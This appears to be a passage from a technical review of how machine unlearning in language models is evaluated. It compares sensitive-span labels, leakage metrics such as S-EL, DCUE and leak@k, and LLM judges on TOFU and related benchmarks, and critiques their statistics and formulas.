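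SEUL's threshold looked much better in Wang and colleagues' own test. It covered 72.0% of the human spans and, by the estimates above, marked about 12% of the remaining text, which would give an AUROC of about 80. Several differences could explain the drop on TOFU. Wang and colleagues used excerpts from web text and software files, where an email address stands out from its surroundings, while TOFU consists of short biographical answers that the model has memorized. The reference labels also came from different annotators. A developer cannot assume that a method will be as accurate on one collection as it was on another.

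Yüce and colleagues credit their reference labels to Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to mark the TOFU answers. In the main part of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report no human check of these labels. ATWU's score of 75 therefore measures agreement with the labels GPT-4o produced from one page of rules, so an annotator that corrected GPT-4o's mistakes would score lower.

Some evidence suggests that these labels are at least consistent. Yüce and colleagues trained a simple scorer, of the same form as ATWU's, directly on the labels, and it learned to reproduce them well after about a fifth of one pass through the data. Random labels would be harder to learn. The labels could still be wrong, however, because a scorer could just as easily learn a mistake that GPT-4o made every time.

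ATWU's own scores start out uninformative and improve as the model forgets. When Yüce and colleagues trained the scorer without labels on a fixed model that had memorized the forget set, it failed to find the sensitive words, but it found most of them on a model that had never seen the forget set.

### Judging labels by their results

Other researchers have no reference labels and look only at how well unlearning works. In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It recognizes questions about the forget set, looks up the closest answer, extracts the forbidden terms and blocks them as the model generates text. The researchers tried five ways of choosing the terms on TOFU's 1% split.

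| Terms blocked | Forget quality | ROUGE-L on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by GPT-4o-mini | 0.1649 | 0.39 |
| Chosen by Llama-2-7B | 0.1649 | 0.41 |
| Every word of the answer | 0.1649 | 0.02 |
| The first half of the answer | 0.1649 | 0.07 |
| Content words the model predicts confidently | 0.0970 | 0.22 |
| None (retrained reference model) | 1.0 | 0.41 |

Forget quality is the same whether GPT-4o-mini chooses the terms or the filter blocks every word, so it cannot be used to compare these labels. The value is lower for confident words, at 0.0970 rather than 0.1649, but this means little because a single answer could make that difference. With 40 questions, the two values correspond to largest gaps of 11/40 and 10/40 between the two distributions.

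ROUGE-L does separate the methods. Blocking every word leaves a reply that shares almost no wording with the original answer, while blocking only the terms chosen by either language model leaves the ordinary phrasing intact. Llama-2-7B did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which is useful for developers who do not want to send sensitive text to another company. But a ROUGE-L score close to the reference model's does not prove that the filter blocked the right terms, since replacing "software engineer" with "civil engineer" barely changes the overlap.

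*OBLIVIATE* (2025), which presents another unlearning method, uses GPT-4o to choose the target words. This takes about 26 seconds for 400 documents on hazardous knowledge. *OBLIVIATE* concedes that GPT-4o may have trouble with "subtle context-dependent expressions", but points out that its method outperforms several others. That is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because the advantage could come from another part of the method.

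### What label errors do to training

If a training label marks too much text, the model unlearns ordinary language along with the secret, and if the label misses a sensitive word, the model may keep that word.

Wang and colleagues measured the first kind of damage in GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, using perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity on dialogue was 43.6 before unlearning and 539.1 after a method that unlearned whole texts. Unlearning only the words below the probability threshold raised it to 179.8, and unlearning only the words ChatGPT marked raised it to 102.4.

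This comparison probably overstates the benefit of ChatGPT's marks, because they determined both which words the model was trained to unlearn and which words the leakage scores counted. The run that used them stopped once its scores were as low as the threshold run's. A model that trains on exactly the words in the test will reach that target sooner and with less damage, even if some of the marks are wrong. The run with ChatGPT's marks needed 13.0 passes through the data, compared with 16.2 for the threshold run. Larger models also had less to gain, since unlearning with the threshold raised the 1.3-billion-parameter version's perplexity only from 26.0 to 28.3.

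Good labels do not prevent the damage caused by a bad loss function. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words GPT-4o had marked, the model's general usefulness still fell by 74%. The model also became worse at predicting the unmarked words, even though the training did not target them.

Yüce and colleagues separated the two effects using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's 10% split. Their score is the percentage reduction in leakage minus the percentage loss of performance on the retain set. The saturated loss is a version of gradient ascent that levels off once a token becomes improbable.

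| Labels | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.5 |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Plain gradient ascent with Zhou and colleagues' labels did slightly worse than the saturated loss with no labels. With the saturated loss, replacing the learned labels with theirs added 27.7 points. Accurate labels therefore matter a good deal, but mainly once the loss function works. A further change to the loss, which softens the update for tokens with uncertain scores, raised ATWU's result from 58.5 to 78.1 without outside labels. These are single runs, so small differences may be noise.

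Cong and colleagues deliberately introduced label errors and measured the forget rate, which is roughly how often the model no longer gives the targeted fact. The forget rate was 0.89 with the original spans.

- **Spans too wide.** Extending every span by three or five neighboring tokens raised the forget rate to 0.93. The answers became less relevant to the questions, falling from 4.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale with the wider extension.
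- **Spans in the wrong place.** Moving the spans onto non-sensitive words lowered the forget rate to 0.78.
- **Wrong decisions by the checker.** A checker filters out replacement answers that still reveal the secret. Reversing 10% of its decisions at random lowered the forget rate to 0.83, and reversing 20% lowered it to 0.80.

Performance on the retain set hardly changed in any of these tests, probably because the method also trains on that set directly.

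Surprisingly, the model still forgot most of the facts when the labeled spans covered the wrong words. One likely reason is that the training also makes the whole original answer less probable, so the spans only add emphasis. When Cong and colleagues removed that emphasis, the forget rate was 0.72. Misplaced labels would presumably do much more harm to a method that trained only on the marked words.

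The random reversals are also milder than many real errors. A checker that is wrong 10% of the time at random makes scattered mistakes, which the other examples can partly offset. A checker that never flags job descriptions as leaks might have the same overall error rate, but it would let through every replacement answer that gives away someone's profession. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover such systematic errors.

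### What label errors do to a check

Errors in training labels can usually be detected. Marking too much text worsens performance on the retain set or raises perplexity, and a fact that the training missed shows up as leakage if the labels used for the check are good. If the labels used for the check are wrong, the results are misleading.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the language model that labeled the text missed 22 of the 90 spans that humans marked, or about a quarter. If an evaluator used that model's labels to measure leakage, the updated model could repeat all 22 spans word for word and the leakage score would not change.

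The extra marks distort the score too. In an average 200-token text, the language model marked 19 tokens, and the people had also marked only about 5 of them. If one updated model reproduced only those 5 tokens and another reproduced only the other 14, a score that counts all 19 equally would show 26% leakage for the first and 74% for the second. The evaluator would prefer the first model, even though it is the only one that reproduces tokens the people considered sensitive.

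Labeling errors are most serious when training and checking use the same labels. If the annotator passes over "civil engineer" as an ordinary description, neither the training nor the check covers it. The model can then state the profession of Hsiao's father and still receive a leakage score of zero. Cong and colleagues describe their spans as a resource for evaluation only, but they also used them to train their own method and two of the comparison methods.

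Using a different annotator for the check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues paired the probability threshold with ChatGPT, which works very differently. Two language models with similar instructions are more likely to overlook the same words. To catch what both annotators missed, someone has to read a sample of the text that neither marked.

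## How can a model be checked term by term?

Scoring only the marked words often gives a different result from scoring the whole answer, and it can change which model appears to have forgotten more.

### Why whole-answer scores mislead

Cong and colleagues compared several updated models on 200 questions from TOFU's 10% split. The table gives each model's word overlap with the original answers, its knowledge forget rate (the share of answers that count as no longer giving the fact), and GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of its fluency.

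| Update | ROUGE-L | Knowledge forget rate | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Wan and colleagues' token selection | 0.18 | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| ReLearn | 0.27 | 0.92 | 3.87 |
| Cong and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.89 | 4.93 |

Cong and colleagues' method removed more facts than Wan and colleagues' method, even though its answers overlapped much more with the originals and gave it the worst ROUGE-L score of the five methods. The overlap is high because the method keeps the harmless wording. For example, "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa works in a technical field" shares six of the reference answer's nine words, in order, so it scores 0.67 without naming his profession.

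Gradient ascent did best on both measures by producing gibberish, and the forget rate has no defense against this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, introduced the measure along with an unlearning method that trains the model on vague replacement answers. They count an answer as forgotten if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 30% of the key entities in the reference answer appear in the new answer.
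- A language-inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, finds that the new answer contradicts the reference.

A row of question marks passes a check for sensitive entities because it contains none. People also pass such output when they rate forgetting separately from quality. Cong and colleagues' three human raters gave gradient ascent 2.98 out of 3 for forgetting and 1.06 for fluency.

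The 30% threshold also misses some real leaks. If the reference answer has four key entities and the updated model still gives one of them, coverage is 25% and the answer can count as forgotten. A paraphrase such as "He designs roads and bridges for a living" may also be counted as forgotten if the software matches entities by their wording.

Comparing meanings instead of words does not solve the problem. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. An updated model used almost the same sentence but said that she writes fantasy. The cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of the two sentences' meanings, was still 0.83, slightly higher than the ROUGE-L of 0.8.

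A rival method's score also depends on who runs it. Cong and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.47 for ReLearn on the retain set, where higher is better, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues reported 0.98 with the same base model and TOFU split.

### Extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy

Two older scores measure how much of a training text a model can reproduce. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used them in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* to decide when to stop gradient ascent.

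Memorization accuracy, a metric taken from earlier work, tests a model one token at a time. The evaluator gives the model the true text up to some point and checks whether the model's most probable next token matches the one in the text. The evaluator then adds the correct token, whatever the model predicted, and repeats the check for the next token. The score is the share of correct predictions.

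Extraction likelihood, which Jang and colleagues introduced, lets the model continue by itself. The evaluator cuts the text at some point, gives the model everything before the cut and lets it write the rest, always taking the most probable token. Software then lists the n-grams in the continuation, which are all its runs of n consecutive tokens, and calculates

overlap = (n-grams that also occur in the rest of the original) / (all n-grams in the continuation)

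The extraction likelihood is the average overlap across all the cut points. Jang and colleagues regard a longer opening as a stronger attack because it gives the model more context, so the average covers attacks of many strengths. They set n to 10, so matching tokens count as extraction only when at least ten occur in a row.

They call a text forgotten when both scores are no higher than the average for texts the model never saw in training. As with ROUGE-L, the scores do not have to fall to zero.

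### The same scores for sensitive words only

Wang and colleagues restricted both scores to sensitive spans. Sensitive memorization accuracy (S-MA) counts only the predictions of sensitive tokens. Sensitive extraction likelihood (S-EL) is meant to count only the n-grams that contain sensitive tokens.

Suppose an updated model has memorized "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", except that it now predicts "software" instead of "civil". Each word again counts as one token. The model predicts seven of the eight words after "The" correctly, so its memorization accuracy is 88%. (The printed formulas for both accuracy scores stop one token early and would leave out "engineer", probably because of an indexing slip.) The sensitive words are "civil" and "engineer". The model gets "civil" wrong but "engineer" right, because the evaluator supplies "civil" before the model predicts the next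 word. Its S-MA is therefore 50%, even though it would never produce "civil engineer" on its own.

For extraction, we cut the sentence after "Yun-Hwa", leaving "is a civil engineer", and use pairs of words instead of runs of ten. The table shows four possible continuations.

| Continuation | Ordinary overlap | Sensitive overlap, as described | Sensitive overlap, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a civil engineer | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
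| became chief civil engineer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| is a software engineer | 1/3 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| works in a bank | 0/3 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

Ordinary overlap gives the same score to "became chief civil engineer", which leaks the profession, and "is a software engineer", which does not. Counting only the word pairs that contain a sensitive word distinguishes the two.

The formula printed in the paper does not do this. For each n-gram in the continuation, it takes the part that the n-gram shares with a sensitive span in the rest of the original text, and counts a match if that part is not empty and also occurs in the rest of the text. The second condition never excludes anything, because the sensitive spans are themselves pieces of that text, so the ratio is 1 whenever it is defined. The third column of the table uses a corrected formula, which requires the whole n-gram to occur in the original.

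The model that outputs "software engineer" has an extraction likelihood of 40% when averaged over the sentence's seven cut points, assuming it generates unrelated text when given no opening words. Its S-EL is 0% with the repaired formula and undefined cases counted as zero, but 86% with the printed formula, the same as for a model that has forgotten nothing. Readers cannot tell from Wang and colleagues' published scores which version their software used.

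Even the repaired formula detects only near-verbatim copying, because Wang and colleagues also set n to 10. A model could write "civil engineer" in a new sentence and still score zero.

### What the sensitive scores showed

Wang and colleagues unlearned 32 texts at a time from five models and averaged the results over five runs. They compared SEUL, which trains only on selected spans, with Jang and colleagues' method, which applies gradient ascent to every token. These are the results for two of the models, in percent.

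| Model and update | Extraction likelihood | S-EL | Memorization accuracy | S-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, none | 60.4 | 44.6 | 91.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, every token | 0.3 | 1.4 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, SEUL | 0.6 | 1.9 | 29.4 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 25.7 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, every token | 0.7 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SEUL | 0.6 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 12.3 |

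Before unlearning, both models reproduced sensitive text less readily than text in general. After unlearning, extraction likelihood was higher for sensitive text. In Llama 2 7B, the older method left a general score of 0.7% but a sensitive score of 1.5%, so relying on the general score would have underestimated sensitive leakage by about half. The doubt about the formula makes this comparison less reliable than comparisons within the S-EL column. Memorization accuracy did not reverse, since S-MA stayed below the general score in both models.

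It is hard to tell whether 1.5% is a lot, because Wang and colleagues' main results don't include S-EL or S-MA scores for unseen text. Jang and colleagues' rule uses unseen text as the baseline for the general scores. A model can easily predict some sensitive tokens, such as the ".com" at the end of an email address, without having memorized the text.

SEUL had a lower S-EL than the older method in four of the five models and a lower S-MA in all five. Wang and colleagues read this as better protection of sensitive information at the same level of general forgetting, but general memorization accuracy was similar only in the two smallest models. In the 125-million-parameter model, SEUL did clearly better, with an S-MA of 16.1% against 22.9%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two methods had about the same S-MA, and SEUL had a higher S-EL. In the three larger models, SEUL caused more general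 forgetting than the older method. The gap was largest in Llama 2 7B, where SEUL's general accuracy was less than half the older method's, and smaller in GPT-Neo 2.7B and Mistral 7B. The scores also depend on ChatGPT's labels, which missed about a quarter of the spans that people marked.

### DCUE: how confident is the model in the core words?

Memorization accuracy and extraction likelihood depend only on which token the model ranks first. A model that gives "civil" a probability of 0.4 and "software" 0.5 gets the same score as one that gives "civil" 0.0001. Miao and colleagues use the probabilities themselves in a measure called DCUE, for distribution correction-based unlearning evaluation. It also avoids the need for a retrained reference model. The procedure has five steps:

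1. GPT-4o-mini turns each reference answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and extracts the words that fill the blank. These are the core tokens.
2. Software records the probability that the updated model gives to each core token in the forget set.
3. It does the same for the original open model, from before the developer fine-tuned it on any of the private data, and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the two sets of probabilities, as in TOFU's forget quality.
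4. It measures the same gap on a validation set of similar questions that were never used in training, and subtracts it from the forget-set gap. If the result would be negative, it becomes zero.
5. It converts the corrected gap into a p-value. A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of the forget set.

DCUE subtracts the validation gap because the updated model has still learned from the retain set. Training on 180 invented authors changes the probabilities a model assigns to answers about the other 20, even if it never saw them. If the gap is 0.45 on the forget set and 0.15 on the validation set, DCUE attributes 0.15 to the retained data and tests the remaining 0.30.

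Miao and colleagues checked the first 200 extractions from each set by hand and found 97% correct for the forget set and 96% for the validation set. To test the correction, they drew 100 random validation sets and compared DCUE's p-values with those from a real retrained model. They did this for a model with no unlearning and for the retrained model itself. Only one of 200 results disagreed for the small model Phi-1.5B, and none did for Llama-2-7B. These two cases are the extremes, so the test did not cover partial forgetting.

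The subtraction is most likely to go wrong when forgetting is partial. These gaps obey the triangle inequality, so the gap between the original and updated models can be no larger than the gap between the original and retrained models plus the gap between the retrained and updated ones. Subtracting therefore gives the smallest difference from the retrained model that fits the measurements, and the true difference may be larger. Even a broken model can pass, because if gradient ascent drives the probability of every core token to almost zero in both the validation set and the forget set, the gaps on the two sets are nearly equal and cancel out. Like the knowledge forget rate, DCUE must be read alongside a test of whether the model still works.

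The p-values for Llama-2-7B were as follows, with 2%, 10% or 20% of the data to be forgotten.

| Update | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Gradient ascent | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| SimNPO | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Retrained reference model | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

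Miao and colleagues rank SimNPO first and report that, at 20%, its p-value is 688 million times that of the model with no unlearning. This multiple is misleading because p-values shrink exponentially as the gap grows. By the standard large-sample formula, SimNPO reduced the gap by only about 9%.

Every method failed by an enormous margin, which Miao and colleagues take as evidence that current algorithms do not achieve complete unlearning. But the methods may have failed mainly because Miao and colleagues applied them too mildly. Gradient ascent wrecked the model in Cong and colleagues' tests, but here it hardly moved the core tokens. The p-values also exaggerate the certainty of the failure, because the test treats tokens as independent, even though "engineer" depends on the "civil" before it.

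Miao and colleagues also checked whether scores stay stable when a developer later unlearns other data or fine-tunes the model on something new. DCUE got a perfect 1.00 in every test, while TOFU's forget quality got only 0.37 for Phi-1.5B and 0.46 for Llama-2-7B after the unlearning of other data. DCUE's perfect scores come partly from its design. The tests used retrained models, for which the corrected gap is usually at or near zero, so the p-value stays at 1 unless the model changes a lot.

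### leak@k: asking many times

Most unlearning tests collect one answer per question and have the model choose the most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots normally sample tokens instead, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Temperature and top-p control how much the answers vary. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

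Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples, where the score can be any measure from 0 to 1. With a yes-or-no score, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks.

To estimate it, they draw 200 answers to each question and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a leak. If c of n answers leak, the estimate is

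1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, leak@1 is 2% and leak@10 is 19%. Drawing just ten answers and taking the worst would also be right on average, but the result would vary more from run to run. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the whole measurement 25 times for one model, the standard deviation of leak@128 was below 0.01.

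The experiment on TOFU's 10% split used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and a language-inference model judged whether each answer implied the original answer. The results are for temperature and top-p both set to 1.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
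| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The last row weakens that conclusion, because the retrained reference model never saw the forget set, yet for 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers counted as a leak. Many TOFU answers, such as a genre or a common profession, are easy to guess in 128 attempts. Only a leak rate above the reference model's suggests that a model retained something from the forget set. For NPO, the excess is 4 percentage points with one answer and 12 with 128. BLUR-NPO falls below the reference.

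RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is the lowest in the table, but a model that gives the right answer far less often than one that lacks the information also differs from the reference, because it has learned to avoid certain answers. The same inference-based score was used to pick out leaks during training and to grade the result, so RULE may have partly optimized for that score.

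Most of what sampling reveals is lost when leak rates are averaged over all questions. With NPO, questions that had not leaked when the model always chose the most probable token leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. These shifts nearly canceled out, so the overall leak rate rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%.

One reason for the late leaks is that a single unlikely token can make the rest of the answer likely. One question in the MUSE benchmark is about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, and the answer to be forgotten is £45.50. After the pound sign, an updated model gave "4" a probability of about 18%. After the "4", the later digits had probabilities between 64% and 86%. Always choosing the most likely token would not have produced the "4".

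Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose even at a high temperature, probably because the most probable token often has a probability of at least 20% and is then the only one that can be sampled. An evaluator who samples with a low top-p will therefore get nearly the same answer each time.

The pattern was similar on MUSE's news articles, where NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one sampled answer to 0.94 with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored these answers by ROUGE-L, which works better here because the reference answers are only a few keywords long. The retrained model's samples also included some of the right answers, such as a new bus route number.

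On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, leak@k is harder to interpret because a model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

If a sensitive term appears in a share p of a model's answers, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a model names the profession of Hsiao's father in 2% of its answers, a single answer will probably omit it, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

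An evaluator who collects 40 independent answers and finds no leak can say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 7%. By the same formula, a rate of 7% would produce 40 clean answers about one time in 20, because 0.93⁴⁰ is roughly 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 2% with the same confidence takes 149 clean answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

These figures assume that the answers are independent draws from the same distribution. If the model always picks the most probable token, asking a question 40 times gives the same answer 40 times. Asking 40 different questions once each estimates the average leak rate across questions rather than the rate for one question. If one question out of 400 leaks every time, a random selection of 40 will miss it 90% of the time.

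A hit can also be luck, which is more likely for some terms than others. A model with no information about the family might still answer "civil engineer" 2% of the time, so one hit in 100 attempts would mean little without a reference model to compare against. If the secret is a ten-digit phone number, one hit in thousands of attempts is strong evidence that the model has kept it.

### What term matching misses

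A list of sensitive terms covers only the wordings that someone thought to include. For example, software that searches for the name "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" will miss "Xiao Yunhua", the same name in another romanization, as well as the person's initials or pen name.

Partly correct names are harder to classify. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked updated models for the full name of an invented author, Moshe Ben-David. BLUR-NPO's most revealing answers were "Yitzhak Ben-David" and "Yossi Ben-David", depending on the sampling settings. The researchers count both as successful unlearning. Checking for an exact match on the full name would give the same result, but scoring each word separately would show that half the name is intact.

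Even a good list of terms will miss some paraphrases. Nobody can write down every way to say that a man is a civil engineer, and adding "bridges", "roads" and "construction" to the list would flag many harmless answers. DCUE has a similar weakness because it measures only the probability of the reference wording. Training could make "civil engineer" improbable while leaving "designs bridges" as likely as before.

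Term matching also produces false positives. "Her father was not a civil engineer" contains the sensitive span but contradicts the fact, and a model that lists ten possible professions may include the right one by chance.

Some facts have no single term to check for. The TOFU question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name relies on her birthplace, birth date and genre being enough to identify her. Model output that contains all three therefore in effect identifies her, though each may look harmless in a term-by-term check. Explanations also spread information across several terms. For a question about how Hsiao's identity has influenced her work, Cong and colleagues treat her identity, perspective and themes as one sensitive unit, because a reader could reconstruct any one of them from the others.

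Cong and colleagues also tested whether facts leak when cues arrive gradually. They turned 80 TOFU questions, each involving at least two sensitive details, into conversations that supplied the details over several turns. Their method's knowledge forget rate was 0.96 for single questions and 0.95 for conversations. But that rate depends partly on whether key entities appear in the answer, so a model that described the father's bridges could still have counted as having forgotten his profession if it didn't name the profession.

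## When can a language model's verdict on leakage be trusted?

A language model judge reads the whole answer, so it can in principle catch paraphrased leaks that a list of sensitive terms misses, and avoid flagging denials that contain a listed term. But judges also make mistakes, and a leak rate means little until the evaluator knows how often the judge misses leaks and how often it flags harmless answers.

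### What a judge reads and returns

The evaluator usually gives the judge the question, the reference answer, the updated model's answer and a rubric (written grading rules). The judge needs the reference answer because it has no other source for details such as the occupation of an invented author's father.

Cong and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as one of their judges. Under its rubric, a paraphrase or a partial disclosure is a leak, but a refusal, an omission or a clearly different fact is not. The judge must ignore writing style and return only true or false.

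Verdicts on borderline cases depend on the rubric. A judge that applied the rule on partial disclosure literally could flag "works in a technical field" as a leak, even though Cong and colleagues count that replacement as safe.

Other rubrics have more levels than yes and no. For the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a judge that assigns each answer one of three levels: it supports the correct option, gives relevant knowledge without directly supporting that option, or is uninformative.

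The judge in Gupta and colleagues' tests gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer the model revealed. They count every score above 0.2 as a leak. The threshold makes the results easy to report as a percentage, but a score of 0.21 counts the same as 0.95, and 0.19 counts as no leak.

### Why judges replaced word overlap

ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as it did with the profession of Hsiao's father. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue for replacing it with a language model judge. They add that a correct answer can score low just because its words are in a different order. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", their software gives "Of France, Paris is the capital" a ROUGE-L score of 0.17, and ignoring capitals and punctuation would raise that only to 0.50.

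The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs "yes" if the response matches the reference answer and "no" otherwise. On 400 answers, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's judgments, whereas ROUGE-L agreed poorly. Six people also checked its verdicts on 360 answers and rarely objected, but they knew each verdict when they rated it, and people tend to go along with a verdict they have already been given.

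Singh and colleagues' second change is to score the worst case over many phrasings. Three small language models each rewrite a question five times. The evaluator asks each of the 15 versions on its own, then again after three unrelated examples from the retain set. The question counts as forgotten only if the judge's verdict is "no" for every answer.

The test used 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials, with short answers that are hard to guess. Before unlearning, a Llama model with three billion parameters answered 76% of the questions correctly in at least one version, 31 percentage points more than with a single phrasing. In a model tested after unlearning with RMU, the rewritten questions alone raised the share answered correctly from 10% to 46%.

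Singh and colleagues also report that switching from ROUGE-L significantly changes how methods rank on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about famous people. The table shows their results for its question-and-answer part, where lower is better. JensUn is their own method. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer a safe reply to the original answer, and rejection tuning trains it to refuse.

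| Update | ROUGE-L (%) | Judge, original wording (%) | Judge, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| JensUn | 1.8 | | 6.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 | | 74.8 |

The ranking barely changes between the first and last columns. Only gradient difference and JensUn swap places, and their ROUGE-L scores differed by only 0.2 points. The published table also shows gradient ascent moving from third to fifth, but its ROUGE-L score was already the fifth lowest, so the "third" is probably a misprint. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, the switch only breaks a tie between DPO and NPO.

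How much the models seem to remember changes mostly because of the rephrasing. With the same judge, rephrasing raises NPO's score from 24.4% to 50.4%. Changing the judge alone would have put NPO ahead of DPO, but taking the worst case reverses that order again.

Taking the worst case also makes the judge's errors matter more, because one mistaken yes among 30 answers marks the whole question as remembered. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean answers at random, 26% of perfectly forgotten questions would fail. On the historical questions, Singh and colleagues' judge did far better, finding no correct answer among the roughly 3,000 from the model updated with JensUn. But JensUn trains a model to reply "No idea", which is harder to mistake for a fact than a fluent wrong answer.

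### A blind check of ten answers

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on TOFU and used it as their judge. In one of two checks, they compared its scores with ROUGE-L on 1,280 answers from 40 questions, eight kinds of adversarial prompt and four unlearning methods. The correlation was 0.924. In 27 cases the two diverged sharply, with the judge's score above 0.6 and ROUGE-L below 0.4.

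Second, one author graded ten of the answers by hand without knowing the unlearning method, the kind of prompt or any of the scores. The table lists these ten answers in order of the judge's score, and the judge classified the first seven as leaks.

| Judge's score | The model's answer | Person's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | An author's gender, correct | Clear leak |
| 0.739 | Invented occupations for an author's parents | No leak |
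| 0.646 | The reference answer about a literary prize, word for word | Clear leak |
| 0.629 | The reference answer about the parents' influence, word for word | Clear leak |
| 0.412 | The reference answer about an author's themes, word for word | Clear leak |
| 0.214 | A loose account of how an author's identity shaped his work | Partial leak |
| 0.213 | The wrong genre | No leak |
| 0.190 | An author's identity, correct, followed by disclaimers | Clear leak |
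| 0.189 | Programming manuals in place of an author's real titles | No leak |
| 0.150 | A statement that the model has no such information | No leak |

The person and the judge agreed on seven answers and disagreed on three. The judge raised two false alarms. One was for an answer that said an author's father was an architect and mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge still scored it 0.739. The other answer wrongly gave an author's genre as computer programming and scored just above the threshold. The judge also missed one leak, in an answer that correctly identified an author as LGBTQ+ in its first sentence and then repeated disclaimers at length.

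A different threshold would not have fixed this. Even the best threshold classifies only eight of these ten answers correctly, because a completely wrong answer scored higher than three that repeated the reference word for word.

The clearest mistakes resemble the ones ROUGE-L makes. The sentence with the invented occupations shares 11 of the reference answer's 14 words, in the same order. The missed leak gives only the first of the reference's two sentences, so it shares much less of the wording. Two cases are weak evidence, but they make the correlation of 0.924 look less reassuring.

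The judge may track word overlap this closely because most of the 1,280 answers were easy. A word-for-word copy scores high on any sensible measure and an unrelated reply scores low, so a good judge and ROUGE-L would agree on both. The judge may also be responding mostly to wording, in which case it would add little to ROUGE-L. The correlation fits either explanation, and it is an odd reason to recommend a judge, since judges are used because ROUGE-L is unreliable.

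The disagreements between the judge and ROUGE-L are more informative, but Gupta and colleagues counted only the 27 answers that the judge scored high despite little overlap. These could be paraphrased leaks or false alarms. They did not count answers with high overlap and a low judge score, such as "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a software engineer". Correcting such cases is one of the main reasons to use a judge. Someone would have to read both groups to learn whether this judge improves on ROUGE-L.

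Agreement on seven out of ten randomly sampled answers also leaves a wide 95% interval for how often the judge and the person would agree across all answers, from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 35%, a sample of ten would still show seven or more agreements about 3% of the time. If it were 93%, the sample would show seven or fewer about as often.

Even that interval assumes a random sample, but Gupta and colleagues picked the ten answers to cover every method, every kind of prompt and a range of scores. Four scored within 0.015 of the threshold, so the judge may well do better on typical answers. They treat the audit as a qualitative check rather than an estimate of accuracy.

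### Why 98 out of 100 is possible elsewhere

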